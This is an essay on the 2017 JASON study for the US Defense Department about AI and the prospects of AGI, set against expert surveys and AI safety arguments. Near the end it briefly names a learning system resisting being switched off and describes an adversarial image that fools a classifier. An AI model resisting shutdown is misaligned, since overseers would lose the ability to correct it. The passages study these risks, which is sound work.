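# The JASON Report of 2017 on the Prospects for Artificial General Intelligence

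## What was JASON asked about AGI, and by whom?

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) is a study of artificial intelligence (AI) research that JASON, an independent group of scientists, wrote for the US Department of Defense (DoD). One of its two subjects was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The study came out during a run of successes in AI that JASON called unforeseen. JASON saw no sign that those successes were bringing AGI closer, and it advised DoD to keep its investment in AGI modest.

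Many JASON studies stay secret, but DoD cleared this one for public release. On 11 January 2017, the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News drew attention to it in an issue titled *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*, and press coverage followed within two weeks.

### The group

About 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON in January 1960, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to advise the government on nuclear matters. The name comes from the hero of the Greek myth and is not an acronym. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, described a group of 30 to 40 scientists with top-secret clearances, mostly academics and about half of them physicists. They met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions from five to ten government agencies. WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists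 Group Vows To Carry On* later reported about 60 members. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, manages the group's contract.

JASON takes on only questions that are well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and it avoids policy. Its answers have to rest on equations and arguments from first principles. Finkbeiner gives the example of a rail gun, which uses electric current to shoot projectiles along metal rails. JASON worked out that such a gun could outperform conventional artillery, but that making it small enough for a tank would take too many breakthroughs, and DoD cancelled the Army's programme. But nobody can specify a finished AGI, so nobody can calculate how far away it is, and JASON probably had to rely more on what specialists told it for this study.

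JASON's standing owes much to its independence, especially its practice of choosing its own members. In the early 2000s DARPA, DoD's agency for advanced research, told JASON to admit three people DARPA had chosen. At the time, DARPA supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, and the rest passed through it. JASON refused and lost the contract. The office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering then provided new funding and later commissioned the AI study.

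Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard, for its article *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, that JASON reports are "purely advisory", though often influential, and that JASON prepares them only because DoD asks for them and is ready to pay. A DoD spokesperson told Motherboard that the department reads every report and considers it when deciding which research to fund. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies, so it is hard to learn much about their influence beyond such statements.

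DoD has not always wanted JASON's advice, and in March 2019 it abruptly ended the main contract, which other agencies also used to commission studies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the US nuclear stockpile, took the group over for a time, and Congress then directed DoD to go on using it (Federation of American Scientists, 2020). JASON still works through MITRE, and Congress requested its study of nuclear weapon cores, *Plutonium Aging* (2026).

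### The commission

Stephen Welby, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, sponsored the AI study. David Han, who ran basic research in machine intelligence and robotics in Welby's office, arranged the briefings. Han's briefing was titled "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence", which suggests that the sponsor saw AGI as the main subject, although the published title lists it second, after AI.

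The sponsor explained its reasoning in the Statement of Work, which defined the task and which JASON printed as an appendix. Existing machines such as marine survey robots, self-driving cars, home vacuum cleaners and planetary probes functioned reasonably well in narrow, highly structured settings, but showed little robustness or ability to adapt in the open, uncertain environments that matter most to DoD. The sponsor concluded that to build agents that could cope there, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It then asked four yes-or-no questions about progress towards that goal, and JASON answered no to most of them.

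The Statement gives no argument for its last step. If a robot fails on rough ground or in a crowd, general intelligence might fix the problem, but so might better sensors, more varied training data or stricter testing. The sponsor assumed that DoD needed AGI, but JASON eventually played AGI down.

The Statement also seems slightly old-fashioned for 2016. It says that general intelligence consists of acquiring knowledge, representing it, reasoning with it and communicating with other agents, and one of its questions is about "tools for knowledge engineering". It does not mention neural networks, the technology behind most of the recent excitement.

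JASON described its charge more broadly, as explaining the technologies behind the recent advances to a technically trained reader with no background in computer science, saying how they might or might not relate to future advances in AGI, and identifying what special role DoD could play in funding basic research. DoD also had a strategic motive. It saw AI as a key technology for its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain an edge over rival powers of similar strength, as it had done earlier with nuclear weapons and then precision-guided munitions. Welby briefed JASON on the plan's elements, which included systems that react faster than people can, joint decision-making by humans and machines, and weapons that can operate under electronic attack.

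JASON and its sponsor differed partly because of terminology. JASON defined AI loosely, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that humans do with their brains. In practice, it used the term for work in computer vision, language processing, robotics and a few neighbouring fields. Such work, which succeeds within a particular task or domain, is often called narrow AI; JASON called it "domain specific". JASON used "AGI" less consistently, for a small research area within AI, for a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can (a definition it took from Wikipedia), and for machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own.

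Those last two ideas are distinct, since a program might carry out any office task on request and have no aims of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study explained AGI only in terms of goals and purposive behaviour. The sponsor had mostly wanted machines that do not break down in unfamiliar surroundings, which is a more modest requirement than either.

### What JASON heard

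JASON drew its evidence from 17 briefings on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016, along with several days of discussion. It thanked the speakers for shaping its perspective but said they were not responsible for its findings. The report names the speakers but not the JASON members who wrote it.

| Speaker | Title of briefing | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| **27 June** | | |
| Stephen Welby | Autonomy / Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Challenges | DoD (sponsor) |
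| David Han | JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence | DoD (sponsor) |
| John Launchbury | A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence | DARPA |
| Tom Dietterich | Artificial Intelligence: Where We Are, Barriers to Progress, Where We Want to Be | Oregon State |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Planning Challenges in Human-Machine Collaboration | Arizona State |
| Peter Norvig | Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | Google |
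| Kenneth Forbus | Software Social Organisms: A Path to Human-Level AI | Northwestern |
| **28 June** | | |
| Lynne Parker | NSF's Research Relevant to General AI | National Science Foundation |
| Nicholas Roy | Representations vs. Algorithms: Robotics and AI | MIT |
| Brian Sadler | Distributed Collaborative Intelligent Systems: A Tactical Offset Strategy | Army Research Laboratory |
| Marc Steinberg | Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, Machine Learning, and More | Office of Naval Research |
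| Steven Rogers | The QuEST for Artificial General Intelligence | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| John Laird | The Cognitive Architecture Approach to General Artificial Intelligence | Michigan |
| **6 July** | | |
| Honglak Lee | Deep Learning and General Intelligence | Michigan |
| Jitendra Malik | Common Sense Computer Vision | UC Berkeley |
| Martial Hebert | Robust Perception and Reasoning | Carnegie Mellon |
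| Stuart Russell | Prospects for General Intelligence | UC Berkeley |

JASON heard from people who cared about AGI. Leaving the sponsor aside, six of the 15 speakers had general or human-level intelligence in the titles of their talks, and they approached the subject in different ways. Laird worked on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind that combine memory, reasoning and learning. Lee spoke on deep learning. Russell was already warning in public about the risks of advanced AI. Dietterich was president of the field's main professional association.

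At least one speaker, Launchbury, may have encouraged scepticism. Since 2015 he had been explaining AI as a series of "waves", the first built on knowledge that experts wrote in by hand. *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Technica Curiosa's text of a public talk he gave, is presented as a "level-headed" alternative to hype about machines surpassing people. The talk has the same title as the JASON briefing, but the two may have differed.

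Every briefing was unclassified, and most of the material came from academics. The study covered basic research, DoD's 6.1 budget category, and JASON noted that it had heard nothing about the department's development programmes. Motherboard took this as a reason for caution and asked whether the military might have a secret AGI project years ahead of the public field. Andrew Owen Martin, an officer of a British AI society, told the outlet that this was unlikely because AGI was not possible. His claim is much stronger than JASON's and is a poor reason for dismissing the worry.

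The shortage of evidence from industry looks like the more serious gap. JASON found that a growing share of the leading research was possible only at large organisations with big data sets and many processors. Yet Norvig was the only speaker from a company, and the list includes nobody from DeepMind or OpenAI, which had both declared AGI their aim. JASON could read what such laboratories published, but it had no briefing from them on what they planned to build next or how much computing power they meant to use.

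### Deep learning in mid-2016

The technology that had changed the field was deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons. Each one takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies a function f and sends a = f(z) to the next layer. A common choice for f in 2016 was max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without this kink at zero, a stack of layers is mathematically equivalent to a single layer, which is too weak even to learn the rule "one or the other but not both". To show what the extra layers add, JASON used two interlocked spirals that no straight line can separate. A network with four inner layers stretches and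 squashes the plane until a straight line can separate them.

Training means finding good weights. The network starts with random weights and produces an output, a, for an example whose correct answer, y, the trainers already know. They measure the error, for instance as E = ½(y − a)². Back-propagation then works backwards from the last layer to calculate how the error would change with each weight. Each weight then changes by −η ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that reduces the error, where η sets the size of the step. The process repeats over thousands or millions of examples, usually going through the whole set dozens of times.

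Researchers had these basic methods by the 1980s. According to JASON, for more than 20 years they lacked enough labelled examples and hardware fast enough to train networks on them. Graphics processors (GPUs) solved the hardware problem. The turning point came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The training set for image classification contained 1.2 million pictures, according to slides from CNA (2017), a US research organisation.

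Progress after that was quick. By JASON's figures, the error rate for what it called image captioning fell from 25% in 2011 to about 3% in 2015, compared with roughly 5% for people. Google's error rate for recognising single spoken words fell from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo program, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. However, some of the incorrect captions were wrong in ways that a human observer would find hard to understand.

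JASON's assessment of self-driving cars was uneven. It wrote in its opening summary that deep learning had made them practical and that policy now held them back more than technology did. But in a passage on military vehicles that Motherboard quoted, JASON expected "at least a decade of challenging work" and judged that self-driving cars were only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions.

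## Why did JASON judge that AGI was not near, and what did it advise?

JASON wrote in its introduction that the technologies behind the then-current "golden age" of AI, chiefly deep learning and the large data sets used to train it, "may impact AGI only modestly", and that "there are no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". The first statement is a hedged prediction, and the second is an observation about 2016.

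### The answers to the sponsor

The sponsor first asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed to build a general intelligence that acquires knowledge. Such a system would have to draw on varied sources, learn from them and organise the results so that a machine could reason with them. JASON replied, "Generally speaking, no." It said recent progress had been enormous and was useful in many areas, but the field "continues to advance in a domain specific manner".

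The next question was about reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain, open domains. JASON answered that deep learning already worked in some partly known open domains, most notably for self-driving cars in cities, but that this progress had not come from creating elements of general intelligence. This weakens the Statement of Work's case for AGI, which was that the sponsor's robots performed poorly in open environments.

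The sponsor also asked whether scientists understood social cognition, the way brains make sense of other people, well enough to put it to two uses. One was to design systems that users would trust, and JASON answered simply "No". The other was to let machines represent a user's goals, plans and perspective. Here JASON saw "considerable potential", as it did in other kinds of collaboration between people and machines, and it added a caution about reliability. (The fourth question concerned safety and verification.)

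### No date and no probability

JASON gave a rough timeline for military ground vehicles but never estimated when AGI might arrive or how likely it was. The closest it came was to quote the AI100 panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, who thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future".

Journalists made JASON's judgement sound firmer than it was. Motherboard attributed to JASON the view that human-like autonomy was "still a long way off, if not impossible", but JASON had not called it impossible. Motherboard's headline, that AI "Won't Threaten Humanity", presented JASON's remark about the opinion of most computer scientists as a conclusion. Secrecy News wrote that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", although sentience was not part of JASON's argument. The Verge's *Scientists advising the US military say fears of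 an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'* called AGI "the near-impossible".

The Congressional Research Service was more willing than JASON to give a timescale. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), it told Congress that experts generally expected general AI to take "many decades". Readers who knew the JASON study only from the press might have thought that JASON had given DoD a similar estimate.

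### Success within domains

JASON judged that AGI was not near mainly because each success in AI was limited to one domain. A network trained on labelled photographs of animals can identify the animal in a new photograph, but that training doesn't enable it to translate a sentence or steer a car.

The term "domain specific" described the finished systems better than deep learning, the method that produced them. Within about five years deep networks had spread through image recognition, speech and translation, and JASON called their effect on AI's sub-fields "nothing short of revolutionary". Some learning also carried over from one task to another. In transfer learning, engineers train a network on a large collection of pictures, freeze the layers that detect visual features, and retrain only the last layers on a small new collection. JASON explained that this works because feature detectors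 are roughly independent of the domain. Moving from one set of pictures to another is still a long way from general intelligence.

### Chess and Go

JASON also argued from the history of board games. People had once thought of chess as a game of subtle human strategy, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with modest chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast, blind searching. JASON stressed this example because it saw special-purpose machines repeatedly master tasks that had seemed to need human-like thought.

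In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), George Johnson explained why Deep Blue's approach to chess would fail at Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering roughly 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A computer as fast as Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, would need a year and a half to choose one Go move if it looked 14 moves ahead, even after discarding most of the possibilities. The search would also be of little use, because no simple formula shows who is winning at Go, whereas chess programs can add up the value of the pieces. Johnson concluded that a computer would need something like human intuition, and that beating a human champion at Go would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

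JASON quoted this passage and replied that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 "did not involve any breakthrough in general machine cognition". *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes how the program worked. Its policy network predicts the next move, so that the search can concentrate on promising moves. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position, so that the search need not continue to the end of the game. The team at Google DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing thousands of games between its own networks, and the team used the results to train the value network.

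Other observers shared JASON's view of AlphaGo. *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, in Scientific American, found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in its algorithms and credited its success to superb software engineering. Johnson withdrew his own test in *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (The New York Times, 2016). He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules. It also needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to pick up from a few.

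Even so, JASON overstated AlphaGo's similarity to Deep Blue. It wrote that AlphaGo relied on massively parallel search even more than Deep Blue had. That may be true of the hardware, but according to Silver and Hassabis, Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. They also reported that AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best earlier Go programs without any search. AlphaGo had therefore learned much of the pattern recognition that Johnson had thought necessary.

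Silver and Hassabis, two of AlphaGo's makers, instead called their methods "general purpose" and hoped to extend them to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. JASON's own report contained some evidence for this. It described a DeepMind program that learned 43 Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score, and played about half of them better than people. JASON also compared AlphaGo to Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, in which a fast, intuitive system works alongside a slow, calculating one, and wondered whether some kinds of problem can in practice be solved only by combining the two.

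JASON was right that a program that can only play Go is not an AGI. But the comparison with Deep Blue did little to show whether the methods behind the program led towards AGI.

### Two meanings of autonomy

DoD already had machines that it called autonomous, and JASON wanted to stop readers from seeing them as early forms of AGI. It argued that "autonomy" has two quite different meanings. One is freedom of will or action, which people have and an AGI would have. The other, which JASON called "much more prosaic", is the ability to follow a possibly complex rule set in response to what sensors detect, as in the word "automatic".

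The systems JASON gave as examples were autonomous only in the prosaic sense. Northrop Grumman's X-47B, an unmanned aircraft about the size of a strike fighter, could take off from a carrier, land on one and refuel in the air. The Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned vessel, could track quiet submarines. Samsung's SGR-A1, a robot sentry for the Korean demilitarised zone, could ask people for a password and shoot them if it did not recognise the answer. JASON said these systems were "in no sense a step—not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. It warned that DoD might be adding to public confusion by using the term "autonomous weapons".

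The Verge objected that the difference would seem trivial to someone standing in front of the gun, and that what matters is that responsibility has passed from a human to a machine. This is a fair point about accountability, but it does not rebut JASON's claim about how close such weapons are to AGI.

A better objection is that the two meanings leave out a large middle ground. AlphaGo's makers gave it the goal of winning at Go, but it learned which moves to make instead of following rules they had written. JASON described this way of training, reinforcement learning, in a later chapter. Programmers give a computer a score to maximise and let it act in an environment, usually a simulated one. A machine trained this way could become very capable without ever setting a goal of its own.

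### A small field with little to show

Finally, JASON described AGI as a small part of one sub-field, knowledge representation and reasoning, and said that AGI's fame was out of proportion to its size and "present level of success". JASON's list of areas that did not look ready to advance rapidly also included some approaches that AGI researchers had traditionally favoured, such as computing directly with complex symbols and building cognitive systems modelled on living ones.

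Others agreed that the field was small. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, wrote that most AI research was on narrow AI, with "some dedicated AGI R&D". It wrote this when introducing Baum (2017), *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which it called the first survey of active AGI projects. Baum defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and did not mention goals or free will in the definition.

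### How well the argument holds

These grounds concern different things, because JASON used "AGI" for a capability, for agency and for a research community. Slow progress in the AGI research community is weak evidence of when someone will build a machine with the capability, because people who do not call their work AGI could build one. The line between AGI research and ordinary AI was also already blurred. JASON treated AlphaGo as a success of ordinary AI, but it could equally have counted the program as a product of AGI research, since DeepMind, which built it, had declared AGI its aim.

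The argument about autonomy concerns agency, but a machine could do any intellectual task on request without it. The X-47B has no goals of its own, but that is a poor measure of how far away such a machine is. Only the arguments about narrow domains and board games bear directly on capability.

JASON also never specified what would count as a sign of a revolution in AGI. Victory at Go had been one candidate, and JASON dismissed it after the event. JASON acknowledged the general pattern in Finding 2, writing that the boundary between existing AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes, and will continue to be". The boundary may shift because people are bad at guessing which tasks need general intelligence, which seems right for chess and Go. But it would also shift if machines were gradually approaching AGI, and JASON gave no way to distinguish the two explanations.

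The report discusses a photograph of a street scene. Computer vision could pick out the pixels that made up one person, estimate another's pose in three dimensions, and recognise that a third was playing an accordion. It could not discuss whether the second person would put money in the accordionist's tip bag, which depends on what people want and how they usually behave. Yet JASON conceded that there was "no clear, bright line" between what machines could do and what still seemed to need AGI. It considered it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could plausibly discuss the tip bag, given data covering a large enough range of human activity.

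If so, more data might take deep learning some way towards general intelligence, and its impact on AGI might be more than modest. JASON could have used its own findings to ask how far. It noted that accuracy improved with larger networks and larger training sets, and that hardware limited the size of both. Researchers typically chose networks that they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. JASON estimated that doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. It also noted that the Chinese company Baidu had reported training on up to 128 GPUs with no loss of efficiency. With 128 GPUs instead of 16, researchers could make the network and the data each nearly three times larger and still finish training in two weeks.

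There were also reasons to expect slower growth. JASON expected each new generation of chips to improve energy efficiency by only about 20%, compared with 180% in earlier decades, and it expected most further improvement to come from better designs. JASON, which is known for calculating from first principles, could have used these figures to project roughly how large networks might become, and asked what the larger ones might learn to do. The projection would not have shown when AGI would arrive, but it would have tested whether "modestly" was the right word.

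JASON was open about how uncertain such judgements are. It called its list of areas unlikely to advance rapidly "subjective", said one could have "a lively argument" about it, and recalled that neural networks had themselves long been "a backwater of AI". This example weakens its case more than it acknowledged. Neural networks took off only when enough data and computing power became available, so someone who judged them in 2005 by their recent progress would not have predicted their later success.

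JASON's best defense is that the sponsor had asked about the present. The sponsor's questions began "Have there been", "Have we made" and "Do we have", and JASON answered in the same terms, writing of "present signs" and of an area "not currently" advancing fast. Those statements can be true of 2016 whatever happened later. But this defense does not cover JASON's prediction of a modest impact, because JASON made it in response to a separate request to explain how recent advances might relate to future advances in AGI.

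### The advice

JASON's first finding was that AI would be integral to most future DoD systems. To be a "smart buyer", the department would need a strong portfolio of basic research and knowledgeable programme officers across the fastest-moving areas. AGI, by contrast, was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". Its third finding was that augmenting human performance with AI was a key application for DoD and closer to practical use than AGI.

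Based on these findings, JASON advised in Recommendation 3 that DoD's portfolio in AGI "should be modest" because the area was not advancing rapidly. It judged that augmenting people with AI was "much more promising" and deserved significant support. JASON did not specify an amount of money for either, and it did not tell DoD to stop funding AGI.

One example of the help JASON had in mind is a convoy of trucks in which only the first might have a driver. The others would follow using that driver's plans and the sensors of the whole convoy. Even this would take difficult engineering. JASON asked what would happen if a traffic light changed when only half the convoy had passed, or if the driver made a mistake and every truck had to reverse.

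JASON also argued that DoD could carry out its plans without AGI. It wrote that basic AI research would contribute to every element of the Third Offset Strategy, the department's plan for an edge over rivals, and that none of those elements depended on future advances in AGI. This was a good reason for DoD not to wait for AGI, but a weaker reason to think AGI unimportant, since planners were unlikely to base a strategy on a machine that nobody knew how to make. JASON itself thought it "self-evident" that AGI would matter to DoD if it advanced significantly.

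The advice suited a department deciding what to fund in the next few years. It is more doubtful as a rule for basic research, because it directs money to areas that are already advancing fast. Companies were investing heavily in deep learning by 2016, so DoD's money might have made more difference in a neglected field. JASON saw some of this danger. It warned that deep learning was overshadowing other promising methods and urged DoD not to rely on it alone. But the alternatives it recommended were also advancing rapidly, and the same rule would have given little money to neural networks ten years earlier.

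## Did AI safety researchers and other experts agree at the time?

JASON wrote that the existential threats people attribute to AI "seem at best uninformed" to "most computer scientists", but it cited no poll. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. JASON argued that the claimed threats came from dire predictions about AGI and had little to do with the fastest-moving research. The only group of experts it quoted was the study panel of AI100, a Stanford University project that plans to assess AI about every five years for at least a century.

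The panel's September 2016 report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes a limited task: the 17 members looked 15 years ahead at how AI might change daily life in North American cities, and they left out military uses. Grosz and Stone, who chaired the project's standing committee and the panel, conceded that the members came from fewer fields and regions than they would have liked. The panel's view was reasonable support for thinking that AGI was not close, but the panel had not asked what most computer scientists believed, and it was writing about the period up to 2030.

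Even Stuart Russell, who had warned about advanced AI and had briefed JASON that summer, accepted the AI100 panel's conclusion about imminent threats. He said so in a 2016 press article, reposted by the website gotcha!, but wondered whether the panel's outlook was too rosy. AI100 had also written that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to study risks to humanity, called the second part of that claim controversial.

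JASON could have found better support in the comments that the White House collected on AI in mid-2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term risks of AI, reproduced many of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence*. Sven Koenig, replying for another professional body, wrote that such systems were decades away and might never exist. But these were officials' impressions of their own field, and someone was already asking researchers directly.

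### What surveyed researchers believed

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey closed on 28 June 2016, the second day of JASON's briefings, but the results came out too late for JASON to use.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three dates or three probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by about 2061).

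These figures depend heavily on how the team put the question. Some respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and others had to give the chance by a given year. The team also asked some of them when machines would be able to do every human occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers:

| What machines can do | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
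|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 15 | 40 | 1% | 10% |
| Every occupation | 50 | 90 | 0% | 0.01% |

The answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so the second row can't come later than the first. Yet the median forecast puts it 50 years later, and the median estimates of the chance within 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. The exact year 2061 therefore deserves little weight. Still, few of these researchers seem to have thought AGI was close, so most seem to have agreed with JASON on timing.

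JASON's remark about existential threats has less support. Answers to the survey by Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents did not generally dismiss the whole subject as uninformed. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 20% to "extremely good". The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% of those who answered thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 11% said it was not a real problem.

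AI Impacts, which helped run the survey, overstated the agreement when it described "broad support" for the conclusions of AI safety arguments. Asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63% of respondents said less valuable or much less valuable. But nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and about one in nine wanted less. Many researchers apparently took the danger seriously but still thought other work should come first.

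Some also agreed with JASON that the public was confused. Of the 74 people who described the most important misunderstandings behind concern about AI, 13 said people underestimate how far away AGI is, and two said people overestimate it.

Researchers who did not reply to the survey had more citations on average and had spent longer in the field, although neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. Machine-learning researchers are also a small part of computer science, so the survey can't establish what "most computer scientists" thought, but they were the people working on the methods JASON described.

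JASON could have consulted an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts similar questions. One group was the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

### What the safety researchers argued

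JASON introduced the worry about AI by citing an open letter of January 2015. It said the letter was signed by "luminaries including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk" and "cautioned against dire consequences". It then quoted Hawking on the end of the human race and Musk on "our biggest existential threat", but neither remark comes from the letter. The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", as quoted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Many of them were prominent machine-learning researchers, and DoD's Statement of Work had described them more accurately than JASON did, as "leading AI researchers and scientists from other disciplines".

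The letter shows that respected researchers wanted more safety research, but it is weak evidence that they shared Hawking's fear of extinction. Loss of control over advanced AI was one of many topics in a research agenda linked to the letter. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, did not know how far the signatories saw themselves as endorsing work on that topic.

The closest thing to a direct reply to JASON is *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who also worked on the 2016 survey, published two months before JASON's report. They were responding to Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, who had polled AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive. Because 67.5% said more than 25 years, Etzioni concluded that experts did not think it a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had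 never asked about a threat, and they asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom likewise thought that survey dates were, if anything, too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

JASON argued much as Etzioni did when it used a panel's finding that AI was not an imminent threat to dismiss existential threats in general. Etzioni replied to his critics that they and he agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would tell on the rest.

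Dafoe and Russell also disagreed with JASON's picture of the danger, which centred on machines with goals of their own. They thought the risk came from building a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, because those people might specify them badly and be unable to reverse the result. GiveWell repeated Bostrom's illustration of a factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips after being told to make as many as possible. This AI understands its instructions and never sets its own goals, so JASON's observation that no existing weapon was a step towards free will, even if true, does not rebut their argument.

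Such a disaster would still require an AI that could plan and act across a very wide range of situations. GiveWell acknowledged that useful AI tools that do not act as agents might come first and change the problem. It called the argument "highly speculative", but thought the stakes were high enough to justify preparing.

### How likely, and how soon to start

Some safety researchers did think the dates mattered. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making group, was making AI risk a priority. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative AI need not be AGI, since a system that greatly sped up science might be enough. He wrote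 that without this estimate AI risk would probably still have been a focus, but a less urgent one.

Karnofsky thought expert surveys were of little use, because respondents mostly gave off-the-cuff answers and might overlook the money and people newly entering the field. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all friends of his. He admitted that the three were not a representative sample and that he could not lay out enough of the evidence to convince a sceptic. Open Philanthropy itself later called the view "very contentious".

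A reader could accept his 10% and still agree with JASON that AGI was probably not near. The two views differ on whether a one-in-ten chance deserves work in advance. Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher whom Karnofsky quoted, said he did not work on evil AI, just as he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, because it was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. This is a better argument for waiting than distance alone, because early research is wasted if nobody can yet tell what the dangerous systems will look like. The safety researchers' best answer was to name problems that people could already study. Bostrom's institute listed four for the White House, including how to stop a learning system from resisting being switched off.

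In the same month as JASON's report, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California to draw up a list of principles. Under the "capability caution" principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there was no consensus. JASON's report hardly conflicts with this, since JASON never called AGI impossible. But its prediction that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly" was similar to the assumptions that the principle advised against.

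### Where JASON shared the worry

When Motherboard asked Tegmark about the JASON study, he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He considered autonomous weapons the "crucial" issue and wanted an international treaty to prevent an arms race, which he feared would eventually arm terrorists.

JASON's answer to the sponsor's fourth question was also close to the safety researchers' view. Citing the open letter, the sponsor had asked whether people could trust AI agents to perform correctly and could verify that they "do what we want them to do". JASON replied that verification and validation of AI were "at present, immature". It devoted a chapter to what it called the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack, and judged deep learning weak on them.

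JASON thought that this weakness might be built into the method. A deep network has millions or billions of weights, whose values depend on the training examples and even on their order. Two networks trained for the same job will probably give different outputs for some unusual inputs. Nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do, or test it on every input. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is three million numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like noise.

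The chapter's main example is a photograph of a panda, from an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues. The network correctly labelled it a panda, with 57.7% confidence. The experimenters left the network's weights alone and calculated how to change the picture instead. This gave them a pattern, v, that looks like coloured static, and they added a faint copy of it to the original picture, x:

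x′ = x + 0.007v

To a person, the new picture still shows the same panda. The network labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

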